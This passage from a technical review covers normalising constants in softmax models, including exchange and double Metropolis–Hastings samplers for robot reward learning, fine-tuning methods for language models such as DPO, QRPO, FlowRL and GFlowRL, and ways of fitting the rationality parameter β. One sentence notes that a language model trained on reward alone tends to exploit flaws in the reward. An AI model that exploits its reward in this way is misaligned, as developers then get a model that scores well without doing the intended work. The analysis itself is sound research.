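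The cup example shows the cancellation. Suppose the person holds the cup horizontally, β = 1, and the chain always proposes the other reward function. For a move from the horizontal to the vertical reward, a simplifies to exp(−6w), where w is an angle simulated under the vertical reward. For a move in the other direction, a is exp(6w), with w simulated under the horizontal reward. Since exp(6w) is never below 1, the chain always accepts this move.

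| | Exact Z | Z ignored | Largest term | Exchange algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, vertical to horizontal | 1 | 0.032 | 1 | 1 |
| Acceptance, horizontal to vertical | 0.052 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.052 on average |
| Share of time at the horizontal reward | 95% | 3% | 83% | 95% |

The noise in the estimate usually slows the chain somewhat. When the cup is tilted by 15 degrees, the exchange algorithm accepts moves in each direction only 58% as often as a chain with the exact Z would. It still spends the correct share of its time, 80%, at the horizontal reward.

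Murray and colleagues reduce these extra rejections by "bridging", which changes the simulated data in a series of small MCMC steps to make them more probable under the current θ. They compared the exchange algorithm with an earlier method by Møller and colleagues, which also uses simulated data but first needs a rough estimate of θ. On a 10 by 30 Ising model, the exchange algorithm produced more useful samples in the same computing time.

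### Double Metropolis–Hastings

The proof requires w to be an exact draw from the softmax model under θ′. Exact sampling algorithms exist for some models, including the Ising model, but not for the motions of a robot arm. In 2010, the statistician Faming Liang replaced the exact draw with the last state of a second, finite Metropolis–Hastings chain. The outer chain samples reward parameters, and at every step it starts an inner chain that samples options. Because θ′ is fixed within the inner chain, that chain can run without computing Z.

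Hoegerman and Losey applied this double Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to robots. Their inner chain starts from one of the person's demonstrations, makes small random changes to the motion, and accepts or rejects each change according to its effect on the reward under θ′. The robot needs a model of its environment to predict the outcome of each simulated motion. In the cup example, the method took 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of outer steps.

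The algorithm is no longer exact, because detailed balance holds for the outer chain only as the length of the inner chain goes to infinity (Park and Haran, 2017, *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions*). In the extreme case where the inner chain never moves, the simulated motion is the demonstration itself, so the two factors in a that contain R cancel and only P(θ′)/P(θ) remains. The outer chain then samples from the prior, as if there had been no demonstration. An inner chain that is too short is therefore likely to make the robot underestimate how much a demonstration reveals.

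Park and Haran suggest making the length of the inner chain proportional to the size of the data, for instance five updates per data point, and checking that doubling the length does not change the results. *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Haran, Kang and Park, 2026) uses a more formal check. When there is one unknown parameter, the second derivative of the log posterior plus the square of its slope averages zero over the true posterior. If the average over the chain's samples is too far from zero, the samples come from the wrong distribution.

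The required length of the inner chain varied widely in Haran and colleagues' examples. For a simulated picture of 30 by 30 cells in four colours, where neighbouring cells tend to match, the check required at least 100 updates. For a network of marriages among 16 Florentine families, three updates were enough. In a third example, a questionnaire on verbal aggression, the model had 78 parameters and the check needed too much memory, so they went back to a rule of thumb based on experience, which they say is the closest thing to assurance about the samples in such cases.

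### One simulated motion for several demonstrations

For K independent demonstrations, the chain must reproduce the factor (Z(θ)/Z(θ′))^K. The exact method does this by simulating K independent motions, one for each demonstration. Because the motions are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Every version of the algorithm in Murray and colleagues' test with N observations likewise needs N exact draws.

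Hoegerman and Losey's published algorithm draws only one motion and uses it K times. The estimate from a single simulated motion is r = exp(β(R(w, θ) − R(w, θ′))), so the algorithm uses r^K, whose average is not the K-th power of the average of r. For example, if r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is 1, but the average of r³ is 1.75. The constants still cancel in the algebra, but moves in the two directions no longer balance, even if the inner chain is perfect.

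Reusing a simulated angle can have a large effect. In one example, there are three demonstrations with the cup tilted by 15 degrees, β = 1, and the simulated angles are drawn exactly. With three simulated angles per step, the chain gives the horizontal reward the correct probability of 98%. With one angle used three times, it gives 79%, slightly less than the 80% from a single demonstration.

This example exaggerates the problem because its chain jumps between two very different reward functions, whereas Hoegerman and Losey's chain proposes a θ′ near θ. For small steps, r is close to 1 and the average of its K-th power is close to the K-th power of its average, so the error shrinks with the step size. A higher β or more demonstrations require smaller steps. Drawing K motions would be simpler, but would take K times the computation of the inner chain.

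*A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017) describes a generalised exchange algorithm that averages over several simulated data sets to estimate Z(θ)/Z(θ′) more accurately. The proof of detailed balance above does not apply to this algorithm, because it depends on exchanging one simulated data set with the real one.

### Simulated teachers

Hoegerman and Losey tested the four treatments on three simulated tasks with a robot arm. In the first, the reward traded off how far the arm pushed a box against how far the arm travelled. In the second, it traded off closing a door against keeping the arm near the table. In the third, the arm poured coffee, and the reward depended on the cup's tilt and the length of the motion.

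For each task, they simulated 100 people with randomly chosen θ. Each person gave three independent demonstrations drawn from the softmax model, with β = 5 for noisy people and β = 25 for consistent ones. With β below 5 the simulated people acted almost at random, and above 25 they always chose the best motion. They measured error as the distance between the true θ and the average of the robot's samples.

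Double Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest error for every task and both values of β, and ignoring Z had the highest. On the box task at β = 5, t-tests comparing double Metropolis–Hastings with ignoring Z, the maximum and sampling gave t values of 7.8, 3.7 and 3.0. With 100 people, these correspond to average improvements of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.30 standard deviations of the difference between the two methods' errors. Most of the gain came from taking Z into account, and the choice among the three methods that do this mattered less.

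The sampling method draws motions uniformly, which works poorly when β is high, while the inner chain starts at a demonstration, where good motions are likely to be. Importance sampling from motions near the demonstrations would have been a stronger baseline. The inner-chain algorithm might also have done better with a separate simulated motion for each of the three demonstrations, since these results reused one motion for all three.

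### Ten people correcting a robot

In the user study, ten people corrected a real robot arm by pushing it as it moved. Eight of them had interacted with robots before. The tasks were pressing a button while avoiding an obstacle, handing over coffee and then moving away, and pushing an object. The reward had three or four features, and each person taught three different reward functions per task. Before teaching each function, the person watched the robot perform the ideal motion, so Hoegerman and Losey knew the true θ.

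Successive corrections are not independent, because people often use one to fix what went wrong with the last. Hoegerman and Losey therefore compared the independent model with one that scores the whole sequence of corrections, for example by adding up the rewards of the corrected motions and subtracting a penalty for large changes from one motion to the next. Z then becomes a single integral over all possible sequences. Because it appears only once in the likelihood, one simulated sequence per step is the right number, and the problem of the K-th power does not arise.

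Treating the corrections as a sequence reduced the error in θ (F(1, 29) = 10.1). Hoegerman and Losey report p < 0.001 for this effect, but that F statistic gives a p-value of about 0.004. Within this model, double Metropolis–Hastings had a lower error than each of the other three treatments (p < 0.001). It also had lower regret, the true reward lost when the robot follows the best motion for its learned θ instead of the ideal motion. Lower regret is the more useful result, since an error in θ matters to the user only if it changes what the robot does.

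Unlike the simulated teachers, the people in this study did not follow the softmax model by construction. But there were only ten of them, and they were reproducing a motion they had just seen. People who teach a robot their own preferences may be less clear about what they want.

### Faster methods from statistics

Double Metropolis–Hastings is still in use, as in *Bayesian inference for the automultinomial model with an application to landcover data* (2026). Haran and colleagues recommend it as effective, widely applicable and relatively easy to program. Its main drawback is that it runs a new inner chain at every outer step. In *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026), it took between 34 and 380 times as long as a method based on the pseudolikelihood. The pseudolikelihood replaces the probability of the whole data set with a product of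 the probabilities of each variable given all the others, so each factor needs only a small sum. This approximation can be poor when the variables depend strongly on one another.

Another approach does the heavy computation in advance. In the coloured-picture example, Haran and colleagues estimated Z at 20 values of the parameter and interpolated between them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. The outer chain then used the interpolated values instead of running simulations. This took 2.4 minutes and was the fastest method to pass their check. Interpolation might also work for Hoegerman and Losey's experiments, where the rewards have only two to four features. Covering a space of many parameters would take far more than 20 values.

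Laplante, Altamirano and colleagues (2026), in *Conjugate Generalized Bayesian Inference for Discrete Doubly Intractable Problems*, replace the likelihood with a measure of fit that compares each observation with a few neighbouring ones, such as the same picture with one cell changed. It measures how well the model reproduces the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, in which Z cancels. If log-weights are linear in the parameters, this measure is quadratic in them, so with a Gaussian prior the new posterior has an exact formula and needs no MCMC. In their experiments, the method was 10 to 6,000 times faster than existing methods and gave similar posteriors.

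The formula applies to discrete data, but an earlier method by Matsubara and colleagues does the same for continuous data such as motions. Like the Laplace approximation, both would probably fail to account for better motions far from the demonstration, because they compare only neighbouring motions.

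## Fine-tuning language models: cancelling, fixing, learning or sampling the constant

A developer who fine-tunes a language model often already has a reward, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes, and wants the model to earn more of it. Z comes up because training aims for a softmax over every possible answer to a prompt. Nobody can sum over them all, and averaging the weights of random answers can be hopeless, as the 10⁴⁰ figure suggested. Researchers have tried cancelling Z, choosing a reward for which Z is known, training a network to predict Z, and averaging over the few answers that training draws anyway.

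### The KL-penalised optimum

A model trained on reward alone tends to exploit flaws in the reward and lose its fluency. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training:

expected reward − λ × KL(q‖P₀).

Here q(x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer x, P₀(x) is the reference model's probability, and λ is the KL weight. All of them depend on the prompt, which we leave out of the notation. Ortega and colleagues used the same objective for an agent that deliberates, so the optimum is the one they found:

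P(x) = P₀(x) exp(R(x)/λ) / Z, with Z = the sum of P₀(x) exp(R(x)/λ) over all answers.

Every prompt has its own Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(x) = λ log(P(x)/P₀(x)) + λ log Z.

The objective then equals λ log Z − λ KL(q‖P), as in Dymetman's derivation of the softmax. Tan and Hong (2025) use this identity in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* to show that a model falls short of the best possible score by exactly λ times its KL divergence from the optimum.

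Many papers, including *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), write β for the KL weight, which we call λ throughout. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) instead use β for the multiplier on the reward, which is 1/λ. A β of 0.1 in one paper can therefore mean the same penalty as a β of 10 in another.

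### Direct preference optimisation: cancelling Z

Much training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a rater preferred. The standard model of the rater, the Bradley–Terry model, is a softmax with two options:

probability of preferring x₁ to x₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x₁) − R(x₂)))).

It treats all raters as equally reliable. Developers can fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model against it by reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* removes the separate reward model. It writes both rewards in terms of the optimal model, using the equation above, and subtracts:

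R(x₁) − R(x₂) = λ log(P(x₁)/P₀(x₁)) − λ log(P(x₂)/P₀(x₂)).

Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the two λ log Z terms cancel. Replacing P with q, the model being trained, gives a formula for the probability of each rater's choice. Training then adjusts q to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each step needs only the probabilities of the two answers under q and P₀.

For example, if raters prefer x₁ to x₂ nine times out of ten, the difference in reward is log 9, or about 2.2. At λ = 0.1, the model must multiply the reference model's odds of x₁ over x₂ by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Small changes to each token (a word or piece of a word) can achieve this, because a text's probability is a product over all its tokens. Changing the probability of each of 200 tokens by about a tenth is enough.

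Cancelling Z loses any constant added to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt, because choices between pairs depend only on differences in reward. This does not matter for the optimal model, which *Direct Preference Optimization* proves is the same whatever the constant. If the data covered every answer, the differences would determine q, because probabilities must add up to one.

The missing constant matters in practice because real data sets have only a few answers per prompt. Halving the preferred answer's probability and quartering the other's reduces the loss as much as doubling the preferred answer's probability and leaving the other's unchanged. Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on pairs often lowers the probability of both answers, and that the lost probability can move to texts outside the data. The method also lowers the probability of the worse answer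 in a pair, even if that answer is better than anything the model currently writes. Converting scores to preferences also discards the size of the gap, so a program that passes 90% of its tests is preferred just as strongly to one that passes 80% as to one that passes none.

### Quantile rewards: fixing Z in advance

To train on one answer at a time, a developer can give each answer a target. Rearranging the equation for the reward gives the squared error

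(R(x) − λ log Z − λ log(q(x)/P₀(x)))²,

which is zero for every answer when q is the optimum. The target for log(q(x)/P₀(x)) is R(x)/λ − log Z, so this method needs the value of Z.

Matrenok and colleagues' quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) replaces the reward with the answer's rank, the share of reference answers that score no higher. An answer that beats 90% of them has a reward of 0.9, whatever its original score. If scores rarely tie, the ranks of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because by definition 30% of these answers have a rank of at most 0.3, and so on for every other share. Z is the average of exp(rank/λ) over these answers, so it is an integral over an even spread:

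Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/λ) dt = λ(exp(1/λ) − 1).

This is the same for every prompt and every reward model. At λ = 0.1 it is about 2,203, which gives the following targets.

| Rank of the answer | exp(rank/λ) | Optimal probability, as a multiple of the reference model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 148 | 0.07 |
| 0.77 | 2,208 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 8,103 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 10 |

Training therefore raises an answer's probability only if the answer ranks in the top 23%, and never by more than a factor of about 1/λ. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the optimal model behaves roughly like one that generates 1/λ + 1 answers (11 here) and returns the best.

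The developer still has to estimate each rank by sampling reference answers, but this is much easier than estimating a sharply peaked Z, because a rank always lies between 0 and 1. The team used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt. Using more helped when the training answers came from the reference model. When the training answers came from a stronger model, one to three reference answers were enough, since most of the training answers ranked near the top.

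Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), REBEL and SimPO. They trained 225 models with each method. REBEL fits the difference in reward between two answers, so it uses the size of that difference. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. These rates are corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. The last row gives the percentage of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

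| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO is clearly ahead on Llama, but on Mistral it does about as well as SimPO. Without the correction for length, DPO and SimPO beat QRPO or come within a few points of it on both Mistral data sets. On Magpie-Air, for example, they win 49.8% and 49.9% of comparisons, against 46.6% for QRPO. The LeetCode result fits the argument that preferences waste information, except that REBEL, which keeps the size of the reward gap, did worse than DPO.

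The best chat results came at λ = 0.0003. At that value, training raises the probability only of answers that would rank in the top 0.24% of the reference model's, so it lowers the probability of nearly every answer in the data. The model improves because it lowers bad answers more than good ones and generalises to better answers it has not seen. Matrenok and colleagues warn that nothing controls which answers gain the lost probability, and they saw models trained this way improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply. For large training programmes, they recommend several rounds at a higher λ, each using the latest model as the new reference.

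Once a model is much better than its reference, nearly all its answers have a rank close to 1, and the ranks no longer distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Updating the reference also deals with this weakness. QRPO makes it possible to calculate Z exactly by changing the reward, which also changes the optimum. Developers can reshape the ranks with any function f for which the integral of exp(f(t)/λ) is finite, and Z is then that integral.

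### FlowRL: learning Z

Other methods keep the original reward and approximate Z. Matrenok and colleagues mention DRO, a 2024 method that learns Z together with the model, and KTO, which drops Z. Zhu and colleagues returned to learning Z for reasoning models, which write long solutions to mathematical and programming problems. They worried that standard reinforcement learning settles on one way of solving a problem and neglects other valid ones. A softmax optimum avoids this because two correct answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

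FlowRL minimises

(log Z_φ + log(q(x)/P₀(x)) − R(x)/λ)²,

which is the squared error from the last section divided by λ². Z_φ is the output of a small network with three layers, which reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt. For each prompt, the language model writes eight answers, and training adjusts both the model and the network to reduce the error. Zhu and colleagues set 1/λ to 15. They also normalise the rewards within each group of eight, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

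The FlowRL paper compares its method with PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and favours answers that score above the prediction, while GRPO favours answers that score above their group's average. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 10.0 percentage points higher than GRPO's and 5.1 points higher than PPO's.

### GFlowRL: averaging over the batch

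Liu and colleagues argue that FlowRL's gains have little to do with the network that learns the constant. The language model is already well trained and needs only small changes, but the network starts from random values and has a few hundred steps to learn a different constant for every prompt. In the logs of a published FlowRL run, the length of the gradient exceeded a million on 55 of 421 steps. It never exceeded 6.2 for GRPO or for Liu and colleagues' own method.

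Their method, GFlowRL, removes the network. It replaces log Z with the average, over the answers already drawn for the prompt, of

R(x)/λ − log(q(x)/P₀(x)).

At the optimum, this quantity equals log Z for every answer. GFlowRL also limits the error any one answer can contribute, a technique Liu and colleagues call flow-gap clipping. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the six mathematics benchmarks.

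| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| FlowRL, random log Z | 36.2 | 44.7 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 |

In the "random log Z" runs, Liu and colleagues replaced the network's output with random numbers that had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, to match the values the network had produced. This made no difference to the smaller model, which supports their view that the network had learned nothing useful. But it lowered the larger model's score by 3.7 points, so the network may have learned something for that model. The smaller model did worse with a constant log Z, reaching only 25.3%. This is hard to reconcile with either result, because random numbers around a fixed mean should not do better than a fixed number.

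The case for the batch average is also weaker than it appears in the table. Without clipping, GFlowRL's accuracy on the smaller model falls from 40.9% to 37.0%, so clipping accounts for most of its lead over FlowRL. The comparison with GRPO has a different problem, because Liu and colleagues list a KL weight of zero in their settings. Without a KL penalty, GRPO's objective doesn't reward staying near the reference model. With one, its optimum would be the same softmax that FlowRL and GFlowRL target. Some of the gain over GRPO may therefore come from the reference model rather than from how the method handles Z. The same could be true of the gain in diversity. A language model compared solutions to the same problem and scored their diversity from 1 to 5, giving GRPO 1.2, FlowRL 2.6 and GFlowRL 3.9.

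The evidence on stability is stronger. FlowRL failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and on a task with noisy rewards in which a model learns to make other models give harmful answers. GFlowRL trained successfully in all three cases. On the larger mixture-of-experts model, which has 235 billion parameters, it reached 83.4% after 30 training steps, while GRPO reached 82.4% after 100.

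Both methods divide log(q(x)/P₀(x)) by the number of tokens in the answer, because the log-probability of a long text is a sum of thousands of terms and can make the gradient explode. This division changes the optimum. Liu and colleagues show that if every answer has L tokens, the effective multiplier on the reward is L/λ instead of 1/λ. With their default of 1/λ = 8 and answers of 1,000 tokens, the multiplier is 8,000, and an optimal model would almost never give a wrong answer when it could give a correct one. This may be why accuracy hardly changed when they varied 1/λ between 1 and 10. If the answers differ in length, the optimum also depends on length, though Liu and colleagues consider this effect mild.

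### One success in a thousand

A hard problem with a pass-or-fail reward shows how far the batch average can be from Z. Suppose the reference model solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 1/λ = 10. We leave out the division by length. Then

Z = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 23.

Correct answers supply 22 of the 23, so the optimal model would solve the problem 96% of the time. At the start of training q equals P₀, so log(q(x)/P₀(x)) is zero and the batch average is the average of R(x)/λ. For a group of 16 answers, the table compares this average with the more obvious choice, the average of the weights exp(R(x)/λ).

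| Correct answers among the 16 | Chance | Z from GFlowRL's average | Z from the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.6% | 1.9 | 1,378 |

Both estimates are 1 in 98% of groups, and neither is close to 23 in the rest. With more answers, the average weight would converge to 23, but it would take about 90,000 to bring the error down to 10%. GFlowRL's average would instead converge to log Z = 0.01, or Z = 1.01, because it averages logarithms.

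GFlowRL's average estimates the model's current score on the KL-penalised objective, divided by λ. By Tan and Hong's identity, this equals log Z − KL(q‖P), so it is below log Z by the model's remaining KL divergence from the optimum. Liu and colleagues prove that the average equals log Z at the optimum, but their proof does not extend to the rest of training.

FlowRL's network estimates the same quantity that GFlowRL calculates directly. For a given q, the value of log Z_φ that minimises the squared error is the average of R(x)/λ − log(q(x)/P₀(x)) over the model's answers. Because Zhu and colleagues subtract each group's average reward, this value is close to zero early in training for every prompt, easy or hard. The network therefore had little to learn, and replacing its output with random numbers made little difference because those numbers were small compared with the reward terms, which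 had a standard deviation of 15.

QRPO has a different difficulty on this problem, because 99.9% of the answers tie and the ranks are no longer evenly spread. Matrenok and colleagues recommend counting how often each reward occurs and calculating Z from those frequencies. But a wrong answer still has a rank of 0.999, and a correct one has a rank of 1. At λ = 0.1, this difference raises the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by only 1%, so even the optimal model would keep failing. The developer would have to reshape the ranks to give rare successes more weight.

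### Why a poor estimate can still train well

Write c for whatever number a method uses in place of log Z. If the method treats c as fixed, the gradient of the squared error for one answer is

2 × (c + log(q(x)/P₀(x)) − R(x)/λ) × gradient of log q(x).

When the answers come from q itself, the gradient of log q(x) averages to zero, because raising some probabilities must lower others. A c that is the same for every answer to a prompt therefore drops out of the average gradient, however wrong it is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, explain that log Z does not depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient of the KL divergence doesn't need it, and that learning Z serves to reduce the gradient's variance. In reinforcement learning, a number with this role is called a baseline. (GFlowRL's c includes the answer's own reward, which shrinks the average gradient by one-sixteenth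 in a group of 16 but doesn't change its direction.)

The true log Z can be a bad baseline early in training. In the pass-or-fail example it is 3.1, so every wrong answer initially gets a downward push of 3.1. These pushes cancel on average, but they add noise. The average square of the bracketed term is 9.9 with the true log Z and 0.1 with c = 0, so if the gradients of log q(x) are of similar size for all answers, using the true log Z makes the variance about a hundred times larger. Near the optimum, the true log Z is the best baseline because it makes the bracketed term almost zero for every answer.

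None of this applies to training on a fixed data set. If the answers come from people or from another model, the gradient of log q(x) no longer averages to zero over them. If c is too low, every answer's target is too high, and the model learns to copy bad answers along with good ones. QRPO works with such data, so it needs the right constant, and DPO needs the constant to cancel.

For hard prompts, the lack of correct answers is a bigger obstacle than the error in Z. When all 16 answers fail, GFlowRL's bracket is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Liu and colleagues also filter groups by accuracy, which usually means discarding those in which every answer failed. Their runs on the smaller model used 17,398 problems, with 512 per step for up to 300 steps, so each problem came up about nine times. If we ignore the filter, a problem with a success rate of 0.001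 per answer would have an 87% chance of never producing a correct answer, unless training on other problems raised that rate.

Zhao and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the rare answers are harmful ones the developer wants to eliminate. Training changes an answer's probability directly only if the model produces that answer. In their small experiment with two-token answers, standard methods quickly made bad answers rarer but then made little further progress, because the model hardly ever produced one. When they trained a second language model to find bad answers and used it as a proposal for importance sampling, the probability of bad answers kept falling with no loss of average reward. A proposal trained to find rare correct answers might similarly help with hard problems, if it could find any correct answers to learn from.

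## Setting the rationality parameter when people give feedback

Most of the methods so far take β as given, but an observer who knows a person's rewards can estimate it from their choices. Suppose three options have rewards 1, 0 and 0, and a person picks the best one 80% of the time. The softmax model gives that option a probability of exp(β)/(exp(β) + 2). Setting this to 0.8 gives exp(β) = 8, so β is about 2.1.

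A general rule gives the same answer. A choice with a reward above the model's expected reward is evidence for a higher β, and one below it is evidence for a lower β. The evidence balances at the maximum-likelihood estimate, where the model's expected reward equals the average reward the person earned, which is 0.8 here. This estimate is unique because the expected reward increases with β. A person who always picks the best option earns more than the model's expected reward at any finite β, so their estimate is infinite. A person who does worse than chance gets a negative β.

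The observer needs Z, or samples in its place, to compute the expected reward at each β they try. This is trivial with three options. A road map requires a new backward pass for each β, and for motions or texts, the number of samples needed can grow very quickly as β rises.

The estimate can also be imprecise. Its standard error is about 1/√(nV), where n is the number of choices and V is the variance of the reward under the model. In the example V is 0.16, so the standard error of the estimate of β from 20 choices is about 0.6.

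An estimate of β applies only to the reward scale used to produce it, since behaviour depends on β multiplied by reward. An observer who calibrates β on one task and uses it on another must therefore measure reward in the same units on both. Setting β to 1 by default is an assumption about how large the rewards are.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

Suppose the person chooses among three options 20 times and picks the best one 16 times. The observer assumes a value of β and compares the true hypothesis, that the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, with the hypothesis that the person is indifferent among the options.

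| Assumed β | Odds of the true rewards against indifference |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 to 1 |
| 1 | 1,040 to 1 |
| 2.08 (best fit) | 9,800 to 1 |
| 5 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 1 to 8 |
| 10 | 1 to 68 million |

An observer who assumes a quarter of the right β still reaches the right conclusion, though with less confidence, while one who assumes three times the right β concludes that the person has no preference. An indifferent person makes any given choice with probability 1/3, so a good choice can favour the true rewards over indifference by a factor of three at most, but there is no limit to how strongly a mistake can count against them. At β = 10 the true rewards give each mistake a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so 16 good choices cannot outweigh four mistakes.

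Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain the asymmetry in a similar way. They prove that the probability of a mistake under the true reward is at most exp(−β × the reward lost), so it falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also show that an observer who assumes a very high β rules out every reward function under which the observed choice was not the best, and so becomes overconfident.

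Another of their propositions is that if the person is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the observer assumes. This is false as stated. The proof compares only the weights of the chosen option and leaves out Z. In the first inference example, the two hypotheses give rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 1, 0, 0. If the first is true, option one is optimal, but it is more probable under the second. Still, an optimal choice among n options has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward at any β, so no other hypothesis can make that choice more than n times as probable as the true reward does.

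### Demonstrations, comparisons and stops

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much β matters with simulated people on grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. The people gave three types of feedback, each with its own option set:

- In a comparison, the person picks the better of two paths, so Z has two terms.
- In a stop, the person sees the robot's planned path and chooses when to halt it, so Z has one term for each possible stopping time.
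- In a demonstration, the person chooses an action at every step. Each choice has a short sum over actions, but its terms require planning, because they include the soft value of what follows.

To estimate β, the researchers collected five responses about each of four random, known reward functions. They then collected five more responses about an unknown reward and computed the posterior exactly over a grid of 1,000 candidate reward functions. They measured regret, the true reward lost by a robot that optimises the average of the posterior.

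When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave significantly better inference than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true β. When the people were less noisy than the default implied, using the default did much less harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a low β when no good estimate is available.

That advice is less safe when the robot also decides what to ask. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and had the robot request whichever feedback it expected to be most informative. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for all three underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons. Here, using the right β to select the questions was particularly important. When the default was too high for every type of feedback, the β used to interpret the answers had a significant effect.

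When all three types of feedback had the same β, the best type also depended on its value. Demonstrations were the most informative from careful people (high β), but comparisons were better from careless people (low β). A careless demonstrator chooses almost at random from a large set of options, many of which reveal little about the reward, while a comparison can leave those options out.

In a user study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made demonstrating difficult by having the controls slip. For each reward function, they fitted β on data from the other four. The fitted β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the robot chose the type of feedback. The sample was small,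 and the method assumes that people can adopt an assigned reward function as if it were their own. Ghosal and colleagues note that one could instead fit β on ordinary feedback by averaging over the unknown reward.

### Biases that a fitted β can absorb

People also make systematic mistakes, which the softmax model does not describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators with three biases and fitted β as if their mistakes were random noise. Myopic demonstrators discounted the future too heavily, and those with an extremal bias paid attention mainly to the most intense moment of a path. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it. Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism.

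Lowering β can reproduce some of the effects of a bias such as myopia. Suppose a person halves the value of a reward for every step of delay. If all the rewards were three steps away, every difference in reward would shrink to an eighth, and the person would behave exactly like a patient person whose β is an eighth as large. When the rewards are at different distances, the two match only partly, because the myopic person may prefer a small reward nearby to a larger one further away.

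An optimist, by contrast, may consistently take a dangerous path because they expect to be lucky. Lowering β makes the predicted choices more random, and raising it makes the safe path more likely, so neither change reproduces this behaviour. Consistent with this, the best-fitting β stayed nearly the same across reward functions for myopic people but varied for optimists. When optimism or pessimism was strongest, no reward function in the sample fitted the behaviour well.

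A model that fits a person's behaviour well may still infer their reward poorly. With a discount factor of 0.1, the softmax model matched the myopic behaviour closely and β hardly varied, yet the fitted model still did worse than one given the exact bias. A person this short-sighted behaves in much the same way under many different rewards, so almost all the candidate rewards fitted equally well.

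### A second test of misspecified β

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found that it is better to underestimate β slightly than to overestimate it. Their method approximates the posterior over action values and derives the rewards from it, which avoids solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward. The method normally requires β as an input, and in their main experiments they used the value that had generated the demonstrations.

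For the sensitivity test, they chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal on grid worlds. They trained the method with each of the four values on demonstrations from each of the four experts, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They compared the probabilities that the expert and the learner gave to the best action.

In Bajgar and colleagues' test, the method did best with few demonstrations when it assumed a β below the true one. With more data, using the true value mattered more. This is a stronger result than that of Ghosal and colleagues, who found only that underestimating β was safer than overestimating it. But Bajgar and colleagues measured action probabilities instead of regret, and their experts followed the softmax model exactly, so the test doesn't show whether the result holds for biased people.

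### A separate β for each person or state

If two people share the rewards 1, 0, 0 and choose the best option 80% and 50% of the time, their values of β are log 8 and log 2. The first is three times the second, and this ratio does not depend on the scale of the reward, so the observer need not know it. If the two people might have different rewards, the second person might choose the best option less often because they care less about which option they get.

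*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the situation as well, since people are more reliable in familiar circumstances. The weight of a path becomes the exponential of the sum of β(s)R(s) over its states s. For a single person, only the product β(s)R(s) affects behaviour, so the observer cannot separate the two functions. Lerner therefore assumes several people with the same reward, each with their own β(s).

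The formula does not quite represent local carelessness. If β(s) is zero for a patch of lava, the lava drops out of the sum, and the model predicts that the person will walk into it as readily as onto neutral ground. Someone who is careless only while standing on lava would still try to avoid it beforehand. Lerner recovered the parameters of simulated agents in a preliminary grid-world test but did not run the planned experiments on human data, so there is no evidence yet that β(s) describes people.

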